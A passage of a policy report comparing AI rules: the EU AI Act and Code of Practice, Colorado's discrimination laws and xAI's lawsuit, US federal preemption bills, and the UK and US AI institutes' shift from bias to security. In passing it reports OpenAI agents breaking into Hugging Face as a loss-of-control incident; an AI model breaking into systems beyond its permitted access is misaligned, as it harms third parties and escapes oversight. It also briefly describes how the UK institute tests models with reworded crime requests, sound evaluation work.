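That seems too pessimistic. The company selling the CV-screening program cannot retrain the chatbot model, but it can make design decisions such as removing names from the CVs, comparing the scores of similar applicants from different groups, or choosing another model. A thorough provider could therefore find and reduce much of the bias, although each company building on the same model would have to repeat the work.

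CDT is more persuasive on the information such companies need. The third draft let a developer withhold details of how it had looked for bias in its training data. The final Code improves on this by requiring signatories to answer requests, normally within 14 days, for information that other companies need to understand the model and comply with the Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). But a developer that has never tested the finished model for discrimination has no results to share.

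The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT notes that a model's developer has this duty only if it also runs such a service. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few dominant companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR protects personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a trained model.

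The Digital Services Act gave the Commission grounds to investigate Grok's sexualised images, as the drafters would have expected. But the Act applied because Grok posted the images on X, a very large platform under the same ownership. It would have given the Commission much less power over a developer that offered an identical image generator only through its own small app.

### What the final Code requires

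Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
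- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Unlike the US state laws, the Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The manipulation risk would include a campaign that used personalised lies to keep a religious minority from voting, even if nobody was injured. The Code mentions that manipulative abilities could be used to exploit people's protected characteristics. But a model that only ranks members of the same minority lower when it sorts CVs would not come under this heading, because it manipulates nobody.

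For each of the four risks, a company works out scenarios in which its model could cause the harm. It gathers evidence, tests the model, traces how the harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it. The company must also report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, before the release and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

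Evaluators testing a model must try to bring out its full abilities, using at least the methods available to likely attackers. They should normally have at least 20 working days, and independent evaluators must usually take part. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already found safe, or if it has searched for qualified ones and found none.

Other risks enter this process only if the company decides they are systemic. The company must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. It then examines whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. A risk with these characteristics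 goes through the same full assessment as the four specified risks.

The civil society groups therefore made some progress between March and July. A signatory can no longer ignore discrimination just because it is on an optional list. But it can still conclude that discrimination does not depend on advanced capabilities, and decline to consider it further. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion, but the Code encourages a strict reading of the definition, and the Office would have to argue against that reading.

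xAI is an interesting case because it signed only the Code's safety chapter, in the summer of 2025, a few months before Grok's sexualised images spread on X. Under that chapter, xAI had to include sexual images made without consent among the examples it considered. But it could have argued that they are not a systemic risk, since small undressing sites produce them with freely available models. The strict definition thus excludes a harm because small models can also cause it, even when one of the largest developers causes it on a huge scale.

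The Act's duty to report incidents covers more harms than the Code's list of risks to assess. CDT notes that serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report a serious case of discrimination caused by its model, even though it had no clear duty to test for discrimination beforehand. Regulators could learn from the case, but only after the model had harmed someone.

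### Hiring and benefits systems have to wait

Under the original timetable, the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models would have begun on the same day as the duties for hiring, credit and benefits systems. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also added the nudification ban, gave them separate start dates.

| Rules | Start under the 2024 Act | Start after the amendment |
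|---|---|---|
| Article 5's original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III begin 16 months late, and the duties on products begin a year late. The amendment that delayed them took effect in late July 2026, days before the Annex III duties would have started.

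The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards are meant to turn general duties, such as examining data for bias, into steps a company can follow and an inspector can check. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that without standards and guidance, companies would face higher costs and uncertainty about how to comply. It wanted the duties to begin once this support was ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed.

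The apparent bias of Amsterdam's welfare model depended on the measure used, which suggests that the standards are hard to write. A standard for benefits systems has to specify which measures count, or at least how a city should choose between them. Standards for hiring or border control raise other problems.

The rules for large models were easier to prepare. They apply to relatively few companies, the Commission is their main enforcer, and the Code took the place of a formal standard. The Code was finished only about two months after its May 2025 deadline. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and public bodies and depend on authorities in 27 countries. This explains much of the difference in timing, which need not mean that officials care more about biological weapons than about unfair hiring.

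Critics of the delay regard it as a political choice. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the plans for the Omnibus, which also concerned data protection, as a historic rollback of digital rights. That July, the heads of more than 40 large European companies had called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", but four months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties.

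The Commission could have written its own specifications, as its critics say. The Act allows this if the standards bodies fail to deliver, or if their work does not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. Writing them would have taken time and expertise, and the result might have been worse than a proper standard. Still, the Commission had organised the writing of a detailed Code for large models in less than a year, and it made no comparable effort to have rules ready for employers and welfare offices by August 2026.

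The delay is weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. The companies wanted relief from both sets of duties, and nothing in the official reasons suggests that lawmakers sacrificed one to save the other. Article 5, which protects people from some present harms such as emotion recognition at work, also applied before any of the duties on large models. The amendment that delayed the rules for hiring software also banned nudification tools within months. Lawmakers could write and apply that ban quickly because it concerns one recognisable abuse, whereas a duty to make hiring software fair needs much supporting detail.

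Other laws protect people in the meantime. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Equality law also applies. But these laws mostly work after the harm is done, as in the Dutch childcare scandal, whereas the postponed duties would require the provider to look for bias before selling the system.

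Some systems may stay exempt for much longer than 16 months. The 2024 Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the new starting date, a company that sells a hiring program in 2027 may never have to make it comply with the Act. Public authorities had until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance.

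The EU has shown that a single law can combine a compute threshold for large models with use-based rules for small ones, but the two sets of rules take effect at different times. The Commission can already fine a developer that fails to assess whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. But the AI Act will not yet require a city that introduces a benefits-scoring program in early 2027 to assess how the program affects claimants' rights.

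## Colorado's discrimination law and federal bills that would override state rules

Colorado's 2024 AI act resembled the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It applied to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, however little computing went into training it. Its start was also delayed, and in May 2026 the state legislature passed a weaker replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Washington, President Trump and members of both parties in Congress have looked for ways to override state AI laws. If a federal law covered only catastrophes but stopped states from regulating other harms, those harms could fall outside AI regulation.

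### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English proficiency. Rotterdam's welfare model illustrates the need to include language, since it flagged people with poor Dutch more than twice as often as others.

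Both developers and deployers (organisations that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers what kind of data it trained the system on, how it tested for bias and how they should monitor the results. If a developer learned that its system had probably discriminated against someone, it had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general and the system's other known users.

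Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year, including any risk of discrimination and what they had done about it. They also had to tell people about the system before using it to help decide their case. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

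A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the yearly assessment if it used the system as intended, did not train it on its own data and passed on any assessment by the developer. It still had to take reasonable care, notify people, give them reasons and offer an appeal. The size of the model did not affect any of these requirements.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it, though existing discrimination law remained available.

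### The lawsuit by xAI

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Businesses feared high costs, and many in the technology industry worried that companies would avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The legislature could not agree on a revision, so it delayed the act until 30 June 2026.

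On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI argued the act compelled speech, burdened business in other states, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On the speech claim, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains that xAI considers developing an AI model an "expressive act", so a duty to reduce bias would force the company to change what its models express.

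The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department argued that companies can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by considering race, sex and religion when they build models, so the act in effect required them to discriminate. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes this part of the complaint.

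The department had a point about method. Amsterdam needed applicants' nationalities to measure its welfare model's bias, and it tried to correct the bias by weighting past cases according to nationality. But measuring a gap between groups does not favour either of them, and Colorado's act required reasonable care, not equal results. The act also covered only "unlawful" differences, so it relied largely on what other laws already prohibited. It was easier to attack for exempting from its definition of discrimination the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

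On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement of the act with a temporary restraining order, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Philip Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

The new act replaces the old text only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may formally have begun on 30 June, but Colorado is enforcing neither act in the meantime.

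### From preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It still has no compute threshold. It covers most of the same areas but drops legal services and limits housing to buying or renting a home.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care by developers and deployers against discrimination | None |
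| Impact assessment | Yearly, with relief for some small deployers | None |
| Notice before the decision | Direct notice where possible, describing the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the type and source of the data | The decision and the AI's role within 30 days, with more about the system and data on request |
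| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Liability | Existing discrimination law continues to apply | The same, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

The biggest loss is the duty to look for bias. Suppose a company with 30 employees buys a program that ranks job applicants and marks down older people. Under the 2024 act, both the company and the program's developer had to take reasonable care to prevent this. Under the 2026 act, the developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but neither has to test the program for bias. A rejected applicant will learn that software played a part in the decision, but may not find out that it marked them down for their age.

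The new act is stronger on human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the system. The Dutch civil servants who saw a parent's high risk score without any explanation would not have met these requirements. However, a deployer can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable, and a small business might refuse most reviews on that ground.

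The new act also confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and requires courts to divide the fault between them. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the program's developer 70% at fault, the developer's share would be $70,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the program as intended. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself. Holland & Knight (2026) advised an immediate review of AI contracts because of this change.

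An applicant still has to suspect discrimination and bring a case. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that overseeing the state's employers, landlords, lenders and schools would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week.

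### A welfare-fraud model in Colorado

A model like Rotterdam's might escape the 2026 act. The act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but its definition of a consequential decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". A welfare office could argue that a fraud score fits this description. A claimant's lawyer could reply that the score helped decide eligibility, which the act expressly covers, and that the exclusion is meant for routine checks such as verifying someone's identity.

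The 2024 act was better for the claimant, though not entirely clear. It covered fraud-detection software that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It also stated that it did not restrict anyone's ability to detect fraud, but anyone relying on that exemption had to prove it applied.

Both acts also define a deployer as a person "doing business" in Colorado, which may or may not cover a city's welfare office. A private contractor that scored claimants for the city would fit the definition more easily. A use-based rule can therefore exempt a small system that a threshold would also leave out because of its size.

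### The draft rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. Under his interim draft of 6 October, software is presumed to have "materially influenced" a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision agreed with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

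In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the software's conclusion independently. The Chamber also opposes a requirement to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, and wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

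The presumption seems reasonable despite the objection. Only the employer knows how its staff used a score, so without a presumption like this it could nearly always say that a person made the decision. A reviewer who worked independently should be able to show it.

The consumer groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could still avoid responsibility. Business groups asked for more time at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general has promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so early action against an employer that never checked its software is unlikely.

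Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the old lawsuit as continuing in October. But its equal-protection argument applies to much less of the new act, which no longer requires anyone to prevent unequal outcomes.

### California's privacy rules

New Californian rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They belong to the state's consumer privacy law, whose thresholds have nothing to do with compute. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's. A business is covered if it meets any one of these conditions:

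- annual revenue above roughly $28 million;
- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A recruitment agency that has $5 million in revenue, handles 20,000 applications a year and does not depend on selling data for its income meets none of these thresholds. It could use software to reject every applicant and owe them nothing under these rules. Colorado's law would cover the agency, and non-profits too.

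California's rules also apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't apply if someone who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado requires much less automation. The output only has to affect the result and be more than a trivial factor in it. Only Colorado's list includes insurance and public benefits.

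Where California's rules do apply, they give people more control. A business must explain beforehand how the system works. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The exemption gives employers who want to use it a good reason to test their tools for bias, which Colorado's new act does not.

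The smallest firms have the weaker duties in Colorado and none in California. Neither set of rules covers fraudsters who use cloned voices, because these fraudsters do not decide who gets a job or a loan.

### Four federal approaches

The Constitution lets federal law override state law, so Congress could remove any of these rules, but a president cannot do so by order alone. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. He also criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. Proskauer links the department's part in the xAI case to the order's policy.

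In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call describes in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced part of it as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft by Anthropic.

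| | Whom it covers | Catastrophe | State rules it would override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | States with AI laws | No definition | None directly |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Main safety duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years |
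| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same figures, in one incident of a listed kind | Rules for developers on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Developers of frontier AI | The same figures, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and state suspensions of models |

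All three drafts define catastrophe by the state laws' figures, and none would count a biased benefits model or a $25 million theft with cloned voices as a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would improve on California's law in other ways. Its list of dangerous events includes help with a cyber weapon, so it could cover a deadly attack directed by a criminal gang. It would also make any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody died, so OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

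The bill is also better at covering companies that spend heavily but sell little. Its second tier of duties applies to frontier developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would be in that tier but not subject to California's heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in yearly revenue.

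### Which state laws would survive

Laws against discrimination and fraud would largely survive the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how organisations use AI, laws that protect minors and rules on states' own use of AI. Colorado could still require an employer to explain a rejection, and California could still sue OpenAI for unfair business practices. The bill is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

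The summary is less clear about audits. It describes the prohibited subjects as "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". A state could still require the developer of a large chatbot to audit it for racial bias if "catastrophic-risk" applies to all of these, but not if it applies only to transparency. The federal audits would not examine bias, because they check a developer's plan for catastrophic risk. Congress could avoid this gap by repeating "catastrophic-risk" before the bill's reference to auditing.

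The bill also overrides some general law on the subject it covers. If a catastrophe occurred, its victims could not sue the model's licensed evaluator for ordinary negligence. They would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The June draft would have overridden more. It protected state laws on the use or deployment of AI, but many rules against present harms apply to developers. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have suspended California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Marking such content is one of the few duties on AI companies that might help people recognise a fake image, and it is unrelated to catastrophes.

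A duty to test a hiring program for bias before selling it, like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, would have been a harder case. The program's developer would call this regulation of development, while a state would say it regulates a product for use in hiring. A line between development and use therefore gives more protection to rules that make an employer explain its decisions than to rules that make a software company prevent unfair ones.

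Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act on preemption and leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would override SB 53, the Californian law that Anthropic had supported. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could do so only by persuading a federal court.

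This restriction wouldn't stop a court from ordering an employer to abandon a biased program. But it might hamper a case like California's against OpenAI if a judge wanted to halt dangerous testing. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The executive order is the hardest to reconcile with the defence that other laws cover present harms. It called for a proposal to Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI from preemption, but it did not list exceptions for discrimination, fraud or consumer protection. The lawsuit that followed challenged the only broad state law against AI discrimination. It made an equal-protection argument and did not rely on preemption. If courts accepted that argument, Congress could not restore such a law simply by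 passing a bill.

### Fifty rulebooks

Differences between Colorado's and California's rules illustrate the case for a single federal law. A company that hires in both states has to apply two definitions of automated decision-making, write two kinds of notice and arrange two kinds of human review. If all 50 states wrote their own rules, companies would spend much of their compliance effort comparing laws instead of improving decisions. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that experience with other digital technologies shows that such a patchwork is costly and confusing.

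The size of this cost is uncertain. The Chamber's complaint that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses is fair, but the Chamber's comments don't give one either. Small firms probably pay the most relative to their size, since a firm with 20 employees needs much the same legal advice as one with 2,000.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make this argument too. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But overriding the state frontier laws would save small firms almost nothing, because those laws already exempt them. A handful of the largest developers would save money, and they can best afford to comply with three nearly identical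 statutes.

The bill would leave in place the rules that do burden small firms, such as Colorado's. Congress could relieve small firms only by also overriding these rules on hiring, lending and benefits, or by replacing them with a federal version. Overriding them without a replacement would create the gap that critics fear. General discrimination law would remain, but applicants would lose the notice and explanation that might lead them to use it.

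Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He added that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Congress can therefore override a state law immediately and take years to write a substitute. The June draft's three-year limit would at least have given legislators a reason to return to the subject, but the draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

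A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further, as many American environmental and employment laws do. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but people in states with no AI law would gain some protection. None of the three drafts takes this approach to frontier safety, and none includes a duty to explain decisions like Colorado's.

### The next Congress

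H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It will probably compete with Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI and with any revised proposal from Anthropic. Hashim also expects stronger state laws soon, which would give companies more reason to seek preemption and mean that its opponents would lose more if it passed.

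## How government institutes and international summits chose which harms to study

Legislators who write AI laws depend on other people's evidence about what AI can do. Since 2023 much of it has come from government institutes that test the largest models and from a series of international reports that summarise the research. These bodies make no rules, but they choose which harms to examine, and legislators can more easily leave a harm out of a law if no government body has measured it.

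### Britain's first list

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during its summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute tests advanced models and does research to inform policy, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The government promised at the launch to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*.

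The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The societal effects included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects. The government expected such harms to grow as more people used AI, so it wanted tests before and after a model's release. The following year the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to direct this work.

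Even this remit covered only part of the problem of discrimination. The institute was to study the most advanced AI, so it could have tested whether a large chatbot gave worse advice to people who wrote in a minority dialect, but it would have had little reason to examine a welfare model like Rotterdam's.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team in the institute would work with the Home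 Office.

Kyle described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later, in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave reasons for a change. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change would bring the institute into line with public expectations, though he cited no survey of those expectations.

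The institute's 2023 remit listed bias, which contradicts the claim that bias had never been a priority. The institute may still have done little work on it.

Kyle's point about models' rising abilities is a good reason to test more for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain why the institute should stop studying bias, because nothing he cited suggested that models had become fairer. He could have expanded the security work and kept a small team on discrimination. The technology didn't require the institute to drop the subject; that was a decision about how to use its staff and money.

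Politics may have contributed. That week JD Vance, the US vice-president, had urged governments at a summit in Paris not to be too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) found a "very similar note" in Kyle's remarks about growth. This is only circumstantial evidence of American influence, and weeks earlier Kyle's government had published its own plan to use AI for economic growth.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government institute had dropped its focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch childcare scandal doesn't fit his concern well, because the government institute was never likely to test a simple scoring model in a tax office. His concern applies better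 to the large models that public bodies have since begun to use.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, criticised the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that security weaknesses in large models make them dangerous in military use. On this view, the UK institute could miss a risk to national security, despite its focus on the subject, if it concentrates on what enemies and criminals do with AI and neglects what its own government does.

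### The present research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk. The table compares them with the 2023 remit.

| Subject | 2023 remit | Current agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and dangerous science | Misuse of abilities | Dual-use Science |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse of abilities | Cyber Misuse |
| Loss of control | A separate priority | Autonomous Systems |
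| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime | Criminal Misuse |
| Manipulation | Effects on society | Human Influence |
| Job losses and overreliance on AI | Not among the examples | Societal Resilience |
| Privacy harms | Effects on society | Not a listed area |
| Bias and discrimination | Effects on society | Not a listed area |

Several of these harms are already common. The criminal misuse team, for example, worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting its auditors. The researchers reworded the requests to create more of them, then tested various models on the larger set. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. A model that often gives substantial help needs better training in refusing.

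These tests covered only single written exchanges, but the institute planned to add sound, images and video, including impersonation in scams. That would bring the tests closer to cases like the theft from Arup. However, the team mainly looks for crimes in which the most advanced models give more help than the internet already does, and a scammer with a small voice-cloning program does not need such a model.

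The societal resilience team studies parts of life where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". That description fits benefits claimants. But discrimination was not among the large-scale risks the team planned to model, which were overreliance, unstable markets, unreliable outputs, job losses, infrastructure failures and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The UK AI Security Institute also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. Discrimination could still come up in the team's interviews and case studies, since the team intends to look for new risks, but nobody is specifically assigned to measure it.

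As it turned to future harms, the institute also kept or added present harms that a government can treat as crime, danger to health or economic disruption. It dropped bias, a present harm that requires a view on fair treatment. Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Such decisions are difficult, as Amsterdam found when different measures of bias gave opposite results. But the institute went on studying manipulation, even though deciding when persuasion becomes manipulation is hardly easier.

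### The American institute

The United States made a similar change four months later. When the Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the Commerce Department said the institute would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would help researchers evaluate emerging risks and address known effects. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them.

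In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It leads tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for hidden malicious functions in foreign AI systems, assesses international competition and opposes foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

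The word "demonstrable" does not explain this selection. Journalists had demonstrated two years earlier that Rotterdam's model treated people unequally, whereas nobody had shown that a chatbot had enabled a biological attack. Lutnick may have meant that evaluators can demonstrate a dangerous ability in a test, but they can test for bias too. His complaint that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" suggests a more political reason, though he did not mention discrimination.

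Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name with support from both parties. This seems right for weapons and cyberattacks. But promoting American industry became an explicit task, and the remit includes no harms to individual rights.

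### The case for specialised institutes

The British government had argued for a specialised body from the start. In 2023 it wrote that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require "very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at and whether the chatbot's advice on them is correct. Publishing the test could help an attacker, so the institute's agenda leaves out the details of its work on dangerous science.

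Research on bias depends less on secret information. Journalists examined Rotterdam's model from outside, and many universities study discrimination by chatbots. The government also wanted the institute to do research that others could not or would not do, so leaving some subjects to others made sense. In his letter, Kyle assigned bias to other work in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and a programme on checking that AI is safe and responsible.

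This is a strong argument for separate teams, but AI companies let the institute test some models before release, while outside researchers usually have to wait. If a new model discriminated against job applicants, the institute could tell the developer before any employer used it. The universities and charities that took over the question would find out later. Another public body could do this work if it had the same access, but Kyle's letter does not mention giving the fairness programmes any access to unreleased models.

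The argument about secrecy also covers only some of the institute's present work. Overreliance on chatbots and emotional attachment to them involve no state secrets, and many academics study both. The institute has kept these subjects because it considers them serious and advanced models make them worse. Its agenda includes both criteria among its tests for choosing research, along with whether a government body is best placed to find solutions. The second test favours harms from the most advanced models, much like the strict reading of systemic risk that moved discrimination down the EU's list.

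Events since the renaming, especially the attack on Hugging Face, have strengthened the case for security work. The UK government's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, was testing the latest models and helping to plan responses to incidents involving AI agents. The government is also considering how companies should report near misses. Kyle could fairly claim some foresight, although a team studying discrimination would not have prevented this security work.

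### Four summits, four agendas

While the two institutes moved towards security, the international summits moved away from it.

| Summit | Who adopted the text | Main priorities | Most specific dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Understanding and managing frontier risk | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight |
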